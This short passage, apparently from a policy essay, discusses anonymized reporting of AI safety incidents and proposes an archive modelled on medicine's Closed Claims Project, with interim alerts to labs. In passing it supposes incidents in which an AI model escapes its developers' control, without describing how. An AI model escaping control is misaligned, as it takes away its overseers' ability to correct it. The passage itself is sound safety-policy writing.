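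Anonymity is harder to arrange for AI labs than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a detailed account of an escape could identify the company. One way around this is an archive like medicine's Closed Claims Project, which Trout and colleagues also cite. It pooled records from closed malpractice claims and drew safety lessons from them. A similar archive for AI could publish full accounts once the lawsuits were over. Those accounts would arrive too late to serve as warnings, so the center would still need to send labs short alerts in the meantime.
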